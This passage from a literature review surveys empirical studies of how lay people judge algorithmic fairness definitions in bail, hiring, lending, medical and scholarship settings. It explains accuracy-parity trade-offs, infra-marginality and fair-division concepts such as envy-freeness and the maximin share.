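Some participants, however, clearly distinguished between an unbiased model and a fair one. One thought a model unbiased because it mistakenly denied bail to 35% of each group, but added that this "still seems like a high error rate." Group definitions of fairness don't account for that complaint because they only compare one group's rate with the other's. A model that mistakenly denies bail to 90% of each group would satisfy them, as would one that does so to 5%. Participants almost never called a model fair if they thought it biased.

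The preference for equal false positive rates is only a preference between two models, and many participants wanted neither. In eight of the twelve versions, participants significantly preferred a human judge to either model, with 58.3% to 80.5% choosing the judge. They did not significantly prefer a model in any version. Even among participants who saw the model that 80.6% considered fair, only 44.4% preferred a model to a judge. Of the explanations for preferring a judge, 76.7% mentioned the ability to decide case by case. One participant trusted a judge to "take race out of the equation," though the history of bail decisions gives reason to doubt this.

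### Hiring

Hiring makes merit more prominent than bail does, because employers are supposed to look for qualified people. Sengewald, Schlichter and colleagues (2023), in *Human perceptions of fairness*, surveyed 258 people about an algorithm that invites applicants to job interviews. They compared demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and found that people considered demographic parity less fair than a more complex definition that accounts for whether the invitees were eligible.

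People might dislike demographic parity here because the employer who selects 45 people from each group rejects qualified applicants from group A while hiring unqualified ones from group B. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both rule this out, but only equalized odds also forbids the employer from hiring unqualified applicants from one group at a higher rate than those from the other.

Whether people want that extra condition depends on whether they think unqualified people are owed fairness. *EARN Fairness* (2024) records the reasons people gave for keeping or rejecting fairness definitions for a lending model, where the unqualified are applicants who would not repay. One person rejected equal opportunity because it ignores these applicants: "I think all the people are important." Another rejected equal false positive rates for the opposite reason: "I will not consider the fairness among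 bad people." Others wanted both conditions, which together amount to equalized odds. The first two people could have disagreed even if they understood the formulas equally well.

*Fairness trade-offs in hiring* (Burda and van Otterloo, 2026) asked 51 people about 12 statements, each expressing the principle behind one of six fairness definitions. Respondents broadly supported leaving sensitive attributes such as gender out of the decision and supported equal true and false positive rates. They were divided over demographic parity when base rates differ. However, respondents could agree with statements without choosing between them. A respondent could endorse both equal error rates and predictive parity, although Chouldechova's identity makes them incompatible in most realistic cases. The survey therefore shows which principles people like, but not which they would give up when two conflict.

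### Four countries and a quiz

Sasaki and colleagues did force a choice, in a much larger survey of 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States. The samples matched each country's mix of age and gender. The survey explained four definitions in plain language: demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and what the researchers call quantitative parity. Quantitative parity requires the same *number* of positive decisions in each group, whatever the groups' sizes. If 200 men and 20 women apply for a job, hiring ten of each would satisfy it.

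The participants then read three scenarios. In one, a sales company hires from a pool with many more men than women, and men have sold more on average in the past. In another, a teacher gives awards for art projects and suspects that some children have had help from parents who are artists. The third is about awards for employees. For each scenario, participants rated the four definitions and chose one to adopt. They could also propose a different rule.

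Participants took the quiz before they saw the scenarios. It had two questions on each of the four definitions, and each question had four possible answers. The researchers kept the 1,532 people who answered at least five of the eight questions correctly: 512 in China, 496 in Japan, 284 in the United States and 240 in France. Someone guessing at random would pass about 3% of the time, so the quiz removes most guessers. But some people who passed may not have understood all four definitions, because a person could get both questions about one definition wrong and still pass.

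In the English questionnaire printed with the paper, the explanation of demographic parity repeats the text for equal numbers almost word for word, and only the worked example is correct. If the American participants read the same text, some of them may have rejected demographic parity because they mistook it for a different rule.

Among those who passed, people in Japan and the United States chose equal opportunity most often. Choices in China varied with the scenario, and French participants favored equal numbers more than the others did. No definition won a majority in any country. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the French result may come from universalism, the tradition that treats all citizens as equal members of the state, but they did not ask participants about it. Gender made little difference in the hiring scenario.

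The quiz also left a more educated sample. About 30% of the Americans surveyed had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with about 50% of those who passed. People with degrees often chose equal opportunity, while people who did badly on the quiz chose equal numbers more often. The researchers suspect that the low scorers were choosing at random. But the low scorers may have preferred the one rule they could understand, in which case the quiz removed real preferences as well as random answers. Either way, the popularity of equal opportunity is established only for people who can work through the definitions, who made up 28% of the US sample.

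Individual participants were not very consistent across the scenarios.

| | China | France | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same definition in all three scenarios | 39.5% | 34.6% | 40.1% | 30.3% |
| Same definition in two | 45.5% | 50.0% | 44.9% | 50.4% |
| A different definition each time | 15.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% | 19.3% |

People picking at random from the five options would choose the same one in all three scenarios only 4% of the time, and would give three different answers 48% of the time. So most participants had some leaning, but it was weak enough for 60% to 70% of them to change their answer at least once. Differences between the scenarios don't explain the changes very well. Sasaki and colleagues expected answers on hiring and employee awards to go together, since both scenarios concern men, women and sales, but they did not find a strong link. Nobody answered the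 same scenario twice, so we can't tell how much of the switching was a considered response to the situation and how much was indecision.

### The conflicting results side by side

| Study | Scenario | What participants saw and judged | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Crime; skin cancer | True and predicted labels of ten people; which of two algorithms is more discriminatory | Demographic parity, error parity, false discovery parity, false negative parity | Demographic parity matched 80% (crime) and 73% (skin cancer) |
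| Harrison and colleagues | Bail | Bar charts of group rates; which of two models they would prefer in use | Equal accuracy, outcomes or false positive rates; not using race | Equal false positive rates ahead of equal accuracy; only sometimes ahead of equal outcomes |
| Sengewald and colleagues | Job interviews | An algorithm's invitations; how fair they are | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds | Demographic parity less fair than a rule that considers eligibility |
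| Sasaki and colleagues | Hiring, art project, employee award | Explanations in words with examples; which rule to adopt | Equal numbers, demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds, another rule | Equal opportunity often chosen; equal numbers more popular in France |
| Burda and van Otterloo | Hiring | 12 statements; whether they agree | Six definitions, including leaving out sensitive attributes | Support for equal error rates; divided over demographic parity |

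Some of these results conflict less than they seem to, because Srivastava and colleagues never offered equal false positive rates, the favorite in the bail study, alongside demographic parity.

The two teams' findings conflict most sharply on demographic parity and error parity, which both teams offered as options. In Srivastava and colleagues' crime scenario, error parity matched no participant's judgments. But Harrison and colleagues found no significant preference between equal outcomes and equal accuracy, and at least 24.4% of participants leaned toward each. The model with equal outcomes also had the higher average accuracy, 66% against 61%, which should have helped it. Both teams recruited on Mechanical Turk and asked about criminal justice, so country and subject can't explain much of the difference.

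### Which explanations have researchers tested?

Harrison and colleagues suggest that the display may explain the different results. Srivastava and colleagues' participants looked at ten people, while Harrison and colleagues' participants saw bar charts, which make error rates much easier to compare. This explanation is plausible, but neither team randomly assigned people to different displays. Srivastava and colleagues' version with menus comes closest to a test. It changed little in the crime scenario, which counts somewhat against the explanation in that setting.

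The wording of the question doesn't seem to explain the conflict, although one team asked what was discriminatory and the other asked which model people would prefer. Harrison and colleagues also asked about bias, which is closer to discrimination, and the only model that participants leaned toward calling biased was one that satisfied demographic parity. If wording explained the conflict, that model should have done well on the bias question.

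Political leanings probably explain little of the difference between the two studies' results. Harrison and colleagues' participants leaned less heavily to the left than Srivastava and colleagues' did, with 48% calling themselves Democrats, but the choices of the few conservatives in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment also mostly matched demographic parity.

Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) review this literature and conclude that preferences depend on the context and on how researchers elicit them. Sasaki and colleagues also report interviews on child welfare in which people favored equalized odds. However, comparing separate studies cannot isolate the effect of context, because the options, explanations and participants also differed. Sasaki and colleagues kept the options fixed while changing the scenario, and their results are evidence that choices shift. Those results don't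 show that qualifications are the reason, although the natural explanation for the hiring studies is that people care more about qualifications when a job is at stake.

Kandul and colleagues tested how the way people are asked about fairness affects their answers, in a randomized experiment with 109 people at the University of Zurich. The participants had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so they were more comfortable with ratios than most lay people. They read about an agency that uses predictions to assign unemployed people to job coaching, and saw tables of correct and incorrect predictions for Black and white job seekers. They then had to choose a criterion for judging whether the agency's decisions were fair.

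One group chose from four criteria with neutral labels. The other group reached the same four criteria by answering two questions. The first was who benefits: everyone who gets coaching, only those who then find a job, or everyone whose prediction is correct. The second was who deserves the benefit. Participants could compare the average benefit of all job seekers in each racial group, or only of those who would find a job after coaching. Anyone who chose the second comparison ended up with the equal opportunity criterion, regardless of their answer to the first question.

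| Criterion | Chosen directly (54 people) | Reached through questions (55 people) | Expected from random answers to the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 31% | 56% | 50% |
| Error parity | 35% | 11% | 17% |
| Demographic parity | 26% | 15% | 17% |
| Equal share of the whole group who get coaching and find a job | 7% | 18% | 17% |

The two groups' choices differed significantly. Kandul and colleagues conclude that ethical guidance helps lay people make more informed decisions about fairness definitions. The last column makes this conclusion hard to accept, because half of all possible answers lead to equal opportunity and the guided choices are statistically indistinguishable from random ones. The guidance may have made people think harder, or its questions may simply have led more of them to equal opportunity. The experiment does show that the way people are asked to choose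 can change which definition is most popular, even when the scenario, the data and the available definitions stay the same.

Information about the groups can have a similar effect. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, participants no longer preferred equal accuracy once they learned that performance differed between the groups. Srivastava and colleagues gave their participants no such background, whereas the hiring scenario in Sasaki and colleagues' survey began by stating that men had sold more in the past. Nobody has tested whether adding or removing that statement would change which definition people choose.

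## How much accuracy will people give up for parity, and when do they accept a gap?

Demographic parity, equalized odds and the other group definitions require exact equality between groups. They set no limit on how many extra mistakes an employer or a court should accept to achieve it, and they don't distinguish gaps caused by discrimination from gaps with other causes. Several teams have tested whether lay people are equally strict, either by making equality require more mistakes or by giving a reason for the gap.

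Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, use the example of a bank to show how narrowing a gap between groups can reduce accuracy. The bank has 20 applicants, ten from a protected group and ten from outside it, and lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 55%. It approves five of the six people outside the protected group who would repay, but only three of the five in the protected group, which violates equal opportunity. It makes six mistakes in total, for an accuracy of 70%. If the bank lowers the cutoff to 30% for the protected group alone, it approves four of the five protected applicants who would repay, and the gap nearly closes (83% against 80%). But it also lends to two more people who will default, so accuracy falls to 65%.

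### From choices to a rate of exchange

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two profiles whose features the researcher has set at random. Suppose each profile is an algorithm with an accuracy of 80% or 90% and a gap between men's and women's error rates of either 0 or 20 percentage points. After thousands of choices, the researcher counts how often people chose each kind of algorithm when it appeared. The figures here are invented:

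| | No gap | Gap of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | 65% | 55% |
| 80% accurate | 45% | 35% |

Raising an algorithm's accuracy by 10 points increases its chance of being chosen by 20 points, or 2 points for each point of accuracy. Closing the 20-point gap increases that chance by 10 points, or 0.5 for each point of the gap. One point of accuracy is therefore worth four points of the gap, so on average people would give up five points of accuracy to close the whole gap. Because accuracy and the gap vary independently, the researcher can separate a preference for accuracy from a preference for equality. With more features, the researcher can estimate these effects with a regression, whose coefficients replace the 2 and the 0.5.

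Requiring exact equality is the extreme case, in which no gain in accuracy can make up for even a small gap.

### Bail and bank loans

In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) ran a conjoint experiment with 9,030 adults who closely matched the US population demographically. Each person read about either pretrial release or bank loans and chose one decision-maker from each of ten pairs. Each decision-maker's profile showed three numbers: the crime rate of released defendants (or the default rate on loans) and the false positive rates for white people and for minorities. A false positive was a low-risk person wrongly jailed or refused a loan.

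The instructions explained that unequal false positive rates raise concerns about fairness and racial discrimination. The profiles didn't show the gap between these rates, so respondents had to calculate it by subtraction.

| Effect of one more percentage point on the chance of being chosen | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | −1.1 points | −4.3 points |
| False positive rate, minorities | −0.8 | −3.6 |
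| False positive rate, white people | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Gap between the two false positive rates | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The loan effects are probably larger because the loan rates ranged only from 0 to 10%, while the pretrial release rates ranged from 10% to 50%.

In the pretrial scenario, closing a 20-point racial gap is worth 20 × 0.2 = 4 points, and lowering both groups' false positive rates by 3 points is worth 3 × (0.8 + 0.6) = 4.2 points. On average, then, respondents valued closing the gap about as much as keeping three more of every 100 low-risk defendants in each group out of jail. The ratio is similar for loans.

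These effects also imply that support for a judge depends heavily on how a gap closes. Suppose a judge wrongly jails 40% of low-risk minority defendants and 20% of low-risk white defendants. If the judge lowers the minority rate to 20%, the judge's chance of being chosen rises by 20 points, 16 for the fewer mistakes and 4 for the closed gap. If the judge instead raises the white rate to 40%, the chance falls by 12 points for the added mistakes and rises by 4 for the closed gap, a net loss of 8. Respondents would therefore, on average, prefer the original gap to equal false positive rates of 40%. They would accept a rate of 30% for both groups, which raises the judge's chance by a net 6 points.

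Equality looked more popular when Bansak and Paulson asked about it directly. About a quarter of respondents ranked equal false positive rates as the most important goal, and about one in five chose low false positive rates. Yet those who ranked equality first gave the gap about as much weight in their choices as everyone else did. Perhaps they support equality more in principle than in practice, or gave the answer they thought was expected of them.

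Another possibility is that they didn't bother to subtract. Bansak and Paulson checked this by comparing people who spent more and less time on the survey, and people with and without a college degree. The gap had nearly the same effect in all these groups, which is some evidence against this explanation, although displaying the gap would have been a better test.

In the same experiment, people preferred human decision-makers to algorithms but did not demand more equality from algorithms. A third of respondents chose between a human and an algorithm each time, and the rest between two humans or two algorithms. In the mixed pairs, respondents chose the human 7.6 percentage points more often for pretrial release and 4.3 points more often for loans, although both types performed equally well on average. The weights they gave to crime, mistakes and the gap were virtually identical for the two.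 In pairs of the same type, the crime, default and false positive rates mattered slightly less for algorithms, and the gap mattered about the same. For pretrial release, an algorithm would need a crime rate about 8 points lower to be chosen as often as an otherwise identical judge, and closing even a 40-point gap would not be enough.

All of these figures are averages, and political scientists disagree about how to read them. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that the average effect can contradict the majority's preference because it combines the direction of people's preferences with their strength. If 60 people in 100 mildly prefer algorithms, enough to change one choice in ten, and 40 strongly prefer humans, enough to change five in ten, the average favors humans. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023),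 in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, reply that the average still meaningfully summarizes individual preferences. Both claims can be true, but a small average weight on the gap doesn't show whether nearly everyone cares a little about equality or a few people care a lot.

### Equal treatment against equal impact

Mourali and colleagues made equality more prominent by asking participants to choose between two algorithms. The "equal treatment algorithm" ignores traits such as gender and is more accurate, while the "equal impact algorithm" removes the gap between groups but is less accurate. In the main experiment, 1,975 US adults each made 12 choices about lending, insurance and healthcare, and they chose equal impact 53.5% of the time.

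The main experiment described the gap in abstract percentages, for example that women were "20% more likely to be misclassified than men". The researchers worried that people hadn't understood this, so they ran a follow-up about lending in which 594 people who had passed a comprehension check saw counts instead. In one version, the equal treatment algorithm wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, and the equal impact algorithm refused 15 of each.

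| | Support for equal impact, main experiment | Support for equal impact, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 2 points of accuracy | – | 83% |
| Costs 5 points | 65% | 68% |
| Costs 10 points | 56% | 38% |
| Costs 15 points | – | 15% |
| Costs 20 points | 39% | – |
| Removes a gap of 4 points | – | 29% |
| Removes a gap of 5 points | 47% | – |
| Removes a gap of 10 points | 53% | 50% |
| Removes a gap of 20 points | 61% | 73% |

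If support falls at a steady rate between the tested values, it drops below half at an accuracy loss of about 13 or 14 points in the main experiment and about 8 points in the follow-up. The experiments also used different samples and scenarios, so the counts may not fully explain the difference.

People also minded large gaps much more than small ones. Under a definition that requires exact equality, gaps of 4 and 20 points are both violations, but only 29% of people in the follow-up would give up accuracy to remove the 4-point gap. A rule that allows gaps of a few points would be closer to these answers.

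The follow-up's design may have made people more willing to give up accuracy for equality. With equal numbers of qualified men and women, both algorithms wrongly refuse 15% of qualified applicants overall, so the extra mistakes of the equal impact algorithm must be loans to people who don't repay. The instructions also presented lower accuracy mainly as a loss for the bank, which is easier to accept than, say, more mistakes in cancer diagnosis.

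The two conjoint experiments imply quite different trade-offs between accuracy and parity. In Mourali and colleagues' main experiment, support for equal impact fell by about 1.7 points for each extra point of accuracy lost and rose by about 0.9 for each extra point of gap, so people weighed a point of accuracy roughly as heavily as two points of gap. In Bansak and Paulson's pretrial scenario, people valued a one-point cut in both groups' false positive rates as much as a seven-point cut in the gap. The units are not quite the same, since accuracy also counts other mistakes. But Mourali and colleagues also printed the size of the gap, named the disadvantaged group and called one of the options "equal impact", any of which could have made people give more weight to equality. Neither ratio can be assumed to describe how the public would weigh accuracy against parity in a real decision.

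Politics made a large difference. The estimated probability of choosing equal impact was 66% for Democrats, 54% for independents and 33% for Republicans. Democrats preferred equal impact at every setting of every feature except a 20-point loss of accuracy. Republicans preferred equal treatment at every setting except a 5-point loss, where they were evenly split. According to the paper's discussion, conservatives preferred equal impact when the inequality was large enough, but no single feature produced that preference in the main experiment. Both parties responded to a loss of accuracy in much the same way, but a larger gap moved Republicans less than Democrats.

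Bansak and Paulson found much smaller differences between the parties in how people weighed the gap and the error rates. Most visibly, Democrats minded mistakes about minorities more than mistakes about white people, while Republicans minded both equally. Perhaps the partisan divide is wider when people choose between named principles than when they compare columns of numbers.

Support for equal impact rose by only 3 percentage points here when being refused had severe consequences. In the accuracy survey by Srivastava and colleagues, by contrast, high stakes made people more likely to favor accuracy.

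People are least willing to choose parity when it means errors for everyone. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 US adults, some of whom chose among four systems. These ranged from one that strongly favored brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that favored nobody but was "highly incorrect". The two more accurate systems received 80% of the choices about prison sentences, 78% for health insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for hiring. Hair color has no history of discrimination comparable to that of race or gender, so people would probably give up more accuracy for racial equality than these figures suggest. One participant reasoned that "at least the algorithm provides correct [result] to everyone else", and others considered a wrong result unfair in itself, whoever received it. People who choose accuracy over parity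 may therefore believe they are choosing the fairer option.

### Infra-marginality

Some gaps appear even when the decision maker applies one standard to everyone. Suppose the employer from the earlier examples can't tell for certain who is qualified, but correctly estimates each applicant's chance of being qualified and hires everyone whose chance is at least 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
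| Stronger applicants | 50, each 90% likely to be qualified | 25, each 60% likely |
| Weaker applicants | 50, each 30% likely | 75, each 20% likely |
| Hired | 50 | 25 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Share of wrong decisions | 20% | 25% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 60% |

The base rates are 0.6 and 0.3, as before. Every applicant faced the same cutoff, but demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds, error parity and predictive parity all fail. Group metrics differ when the groups' underlying distributions differ, a problem called *infra-marginality*. Whether the employer used the same standard for both groups depends on what happened to borderline applicants, but the metrics average over everyone on one side of the cutoff, including people far from it.

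The employer could equalize the true positive rates by also hiring half of the weaker applicants from B. But those applicants have a 20% chance of being qualified, and the employer would still reject applicants from A who have a 30% chance.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use COMPAS data from Broward County to make this argument against equal error rates. In those data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offenses. They suppose society wants to detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of such an offense. Equal false positive rates would then require two cutoffs, 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper prints these in the opposite order, but only this order fits its conclusion that the cutoff for white defendants would be too strict.) A court would detain a white defendant with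 a 20% risk but release a Black defendant with a 30% risk.

A court could also equalize the rates by ignoring information about Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that this works once the predictions for Black defendants are barely better than chance. Predictions that weak would not help anyone identify which of these defendants are dangerous.

A gap in error rates doesn't rule out discrimination either. A group's higher false positive rate may come from a higher base rate or a harsher cutoff, and it's impossible to tell which from the rate alone. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that a common test for discrimination, which compares how often decisions about each group turn out to be right, can mislead in practice. They developed a method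 that estimates the cutoffs themselves.

The strength of the argument depends on whether the risk estimates are correct and whether the difference in risk is a legitimate reason to treat people differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that rearrests are an imperfect record of crime and that past discrimination helped to produce the difference in risk. They still think it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for accurately recording an existing pattern. Someone who believes a court shouldn't pass on the effects of past injustice can reject that conclusion even if every estimate is perfect.

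In *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Hsiao, Roth and colleagues built a tool to study such choices directly. People set the cutoffs themselves and see how competing fairness metrics change.

### Cancer models with 88% and 78% accuracy

The experiment in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* tested whether people accept a gap when they know that the groups differed to begin with. Participants read about a hospital that uses a model to detect cancer. In one example, a model trained only on patients of Race A is 88% accurate, a model trained only on patients of Race B is 78% accurate, and there is three times as much training data for Race A. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems on a scale from 1 to 7:

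- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% accuracy for both races
- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B

Participants rated equal accuracy as fairer than a gap when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed by 10 points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. Its lead was statistically significant over equality at the average level (83% in the example) but weaker over equality at the higher level, where three of four comparisons had p-values below 0.1 but not below the usual threshold of 0.05.

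Even a tie would be surprising, because 88% for both races is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. The researchers suggest that participants judged the final system by how far it departed from the separate models. Participants may also have doubted that a model could reach 88% for Race B when one trained only on those patients had reached 78%.

The amount of training data also affected the ratings. When Race A had more data and better accuracy, the three systems' ratings did not differ significantly. When Race A had more data but *worse* accuracy, participants gave significantly higher ratings to keeping the gap in three of four comparisons. A shortage of data can't explain the gap in that case, so participants may have concluded that cancer was harder to detect in Race A.

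These results are weak evidence about lay people. The researchers recruited through a university's electrical engineering and computer science department, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups about data science, and most participants had technical training. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 186 didn't finish, and the researchers excluded another 109 for answering too quickly, inconsistently or with nearly the same rating throughout. Excluding people for giving nearly the same rating could have removed some who sincerely thought all three systems equally fair. The remaining 85 could follow an argument about training data, and most members of the public may not reason about it the same way.

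If lay people do share this view, switching from one error rate to another won't capture it. A model that is 88% accurate for one race and 78% for the other violates error parity by the same amount whether the hospital collected too little data or the cancers are harder to detect. To tell these cases apart, a definition would need information about the cause of the gap, which the confusion matrix doesn't contain.

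## How do people judge allocations between individuals?

The group definitions don't specify how a lender should treat two particular applicants. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019) asked people how to divide a loan. They used the answers to test individual fairness, the rule that similar people must receive similar decisions, against two rival definitions.

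### Dividing $50,000

Participants read about two people who had each applied for $50,000 to start a business, from a loan officer who had only $50,000 to lend. In one version, the first applicant had a loan repayment rate of 70% and the second 40%. Participants rated the fairness of three decisions on a scale from 1 to 9: giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate, giving each applicant $25,000, and dividing the money in proportion to the repayment rates. The proportional split gives the first applicant 70/(70 + 40) of the money, about $31,800, and the second about $18,200.

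The two rival definitions come from research on algorithms that repeatedly choose between options and learn from the results. *Meritocratic fairness* forbids a lender from favoring a worse applicant over a better one. *Calibrated fairness* requires the lender to favor applicants in proportion to their merit.

| Split at rates of 70% and 40% | Individual fairness | Meritocratic fairness | Calibrated fairness |
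|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 / $0 | Only if the applicants count as completely different | Permitted | Forbidden |
| $25,000 / $25,000 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| $31,800 / $18,200 | Only if the applicants count as different enough | Permitted | Required |

The first study had 200 participants from Mechanical Turk. Each saw one of four pairs of repayment rates and nothing else about the applicants. The second had 1,800 participants, who also learned that one applicant was white and the other Black. The table gives the statistically significant differences in the ratings, where "All" means giving everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate. The results are from Saxena and colleagues' journal version, *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2020), which corrects some of the results published in 2019.

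| Repayment rates | Proportional split | Race not mentioned | White applicant has the higher rate | Black applicant has the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% / 50% | $26,190 / $23,810 | Proportional and equal beat all | Proportional and equal beat all | Proportional and equal beat all |
| 70% / 40% | $31,818 / $18,182 | Proportional beats both others | Proportional beats both others; equal beats all | Proportional beats both others |
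| 90% / 10% | $45,000 / $5,000 | Proportional and all beat equal | Proportional beats both others | Proportional and all beat equal |
| 100% / 20% | $41,667 / $8,333 | Proportional beats equal | Proportional beats both others | Proportional and all beat equal |

People rated the proportional split well throughout, and where it was not the clear favorite, the alternative was often nearly the same. For example, when the applicants' repayment rates were 55% and 50%, the proportional split moved only $1,190 from one applicant to the other compared with an equal split.

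Saxena and colleagues conclude that people tend to prefer calibrated fairness, but liking a split is weak evidence that someone holds a particular definition of fairness. Meritocratic fairness permits all three splits, and a person who holds it can still like the proportional one best, because it only rules out certain decisions by a lender and people can have a favorite among the rest. It therefore doesn't follow that such a person would rate all three about equally, as the researchers expected.

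Individual fairness is just as hard to rule out. The definitions concern the probability of being chosen, so we can treat each applicant's share of the money as a probability. At repayment rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split gives shares of 0.64 and 0.36, which differ by 0.27. If the distance between the applicants is the difference in their repayment rates, 0.30, the split satisfies individual fairness. With this similarity metric, the split also satisfies it for the other three pairs of rates.

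The proportional split is also not quite what calibrated fairness originally required. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the formal definition divides the money according to how often each applicant is the only one to repay. If repayments are independent, at rates of 70% and 40%, this probability is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for the first applicant and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for the second. The first applicant should then get about $38,900 and the second $11,100, a split that nobody rated. At rates of 100% and 20%, the second applicant is never the only one to repay, so the original definition gives everything to the first. When the first applicant was white, participants considered this less fair than the proportional split.

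The applicants' race affected the ratings even though race is irrelevant under all three definitions once the lender knows the repayment rates. At the two widest gaps, participants considered giving everything to the stronger applicant fairer than an equal split if that applicant was Black, but not if the applicant was white. A third study, with another 1,800 people, found a similar pattern for women and men. Saxena and colleagues interpret these results as support for affirmative action.

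The first study suggests a more specific explanation. When the rates were 90% and 10%, about 50 people who were not told the applicants' race considered giving everything to the stronger applicant fairer than an equal split. The roughly 225 people who saw a white applicant with the higher rate showed no such preference. Perhaps participants were reluctant to leave a Black applicant with nothing but did not specially favor a Black applicant with the better record. This is a guess, because the researchers did not compare the studies in this way.

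Money is also unusually easy to divide, whereas most jobs and university places can't be split. Someone who likes a 64/36 split of a loan might well object to a lottery that gives one applicant a 64% chance of the entire loan and the other a 36% chance, although the two are equivalent under the formulas.

### Scholarships and grades

A ranking allows a partial compromise, because everyone can get something but only one person can come first. In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) asked 480 Americans to rate rankings of eight students for merit scholarships, which ran from $8,000 for first place to $1,000 for eighth. Participants saw each student's grade and group. The groups were Black and white for half the participants, and purple and yellow for the other half.

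The researchers built the rankings around two metrics that extend demographic parity to ordered lists. Normalized discounted cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL) measures how far each group is from having its proportional share of the first place, the first two places, the first three and so on, with more weight on the top. Attribute rank parity (ARP) is the difference in how often each group's student ranks higher, counted over every pair of students from different groups. Both metrics range from 0 (fair) to 1 (unfair).

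Suppose groups A and B have four students each, and A's students have the four best grades. Ranking the students by grade (AAAABBBB) gives the worst possible score on both NDKL and ARP. Alternating the groups (ABABABAB) gives the best possible NDKL score, but A's student ranks higher in 10 of the 16 mixed pairs, so ARP is (10 − 6)/16 = 0.25. The order AABBBBAA brings ARP to 0, since each group ranks higher in eight pairs, but its NDKL score is worse than that of the alternating order because A's students hold both top places.

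Participants mostly preferred rankings that followed the students' grades. With four students in each group, the two rankings they considered fairest both followed the grades exactly. One was perfectly fair on both metrics, because the groups' grades were mixed, and the other was as unfair as possible on both. With groups of two and six, participants again considered the rankings that followed the grades fairest.

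Alkhathlan and colleagues also report that participants preferred rankings that did well on NDKL to those that did well on ARP. This probably reflects the same preference for following grades. With equal groups, the rankings built to do well on NDKL reversed the grade order of three or six pairs of students, while those built for ARP reversed seven or eight. The researchers attribute NDKL's advantage with unequal groups to its rankings staying closer to the grades.

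People tolerated reordering more when grades were close together. Participants found rankings of students with grades in the 90s fairer than rankings of students with grades from 60 to 100, although the difference was clear only in some conditions.

Participants could explain their ratings, and they wrote nearly 6,000 distinct comments. Many objected that the awards did not follow merit. Others thought a student's background could justify a change in the order but wanted to know how the committee had taken it into account. The scenario included no information about background except a group label, and it described the awards as merit scholarships, so a strong preference for grades is unsurprising. The same people might judge need-based aid differently.

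Race mattered in only two of the comparisons between Black and white versions of a ranking. When six students with the best grades took the top six places, 92% of participants rated the ranking positively if the six were Black and 70% if they were white. When a ranking moved students with worse grades above the two best, 5% rated it positively if those two were Black and 18% if they were white. Both differences favor Black students, as in the loan study. But each condition had only 40 participants, so in the second comparison about two people rated the ranking positively in one condition and seven in the other.

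### Envy-freeness, proportionality and the maximin share

Fair division is the mathematical study of how to divide things among people who may value them differently. When heirs divide the contents of a house, for example, one may treasure the piano and another have no use for it. The main definitions of fairness in this field depend only on the value that each person places on each item. They don't use protected groups or measure merit by a common standard, such as repayment rates or grades.

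Let M be the set of all items, n the number of people, and v(S) the value that one person places on a bundle S. Suppose this person receives bundle A.

- *Envy-freeness*: v(A) ≥ v(B) for every other person's bundle B. She would not trade with anyone.
- *Proportionality*: v(A) ≥ v(M)/n. She gets at least an equal fraction of the total, by her own values.
- *Maximin share*: v(A) is at least what she could guarantee herself by dividing the items into n bundles and taking the worst one.

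An allocation meets one of these standards only if the condition holds for everybody, each by their own values.

Suppose Ana and her two siblings inherit a piano, a painting, a clock and a ring. Ana values them at 14, 7, 5 and 4. The total is 30, so her proportional share is 10. If she had to divide the items into three bundles and take the worst, she would put the clock and the ring together and leave the piano and the painting each on its own. She would then get the painting, so her maximin share is 7.

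| Ana receives | Value to her | Siblings' bundles, by her values | Envy-free for her | Proportional for her | Maximin share for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 14 | 11 and 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Painting and clock | 12 | 14 and 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clock and ring | 9 | 14 and 7 | No | No | Yes |
| Clock | 5 | 14 and 11 | No | No | No |

Each standard in the table implies the next. If Ana values no one else's bundle more than her own, hers is worth at least the average of the three, which is her proportional share. The worst of three bundles cannot be worth more than their average.

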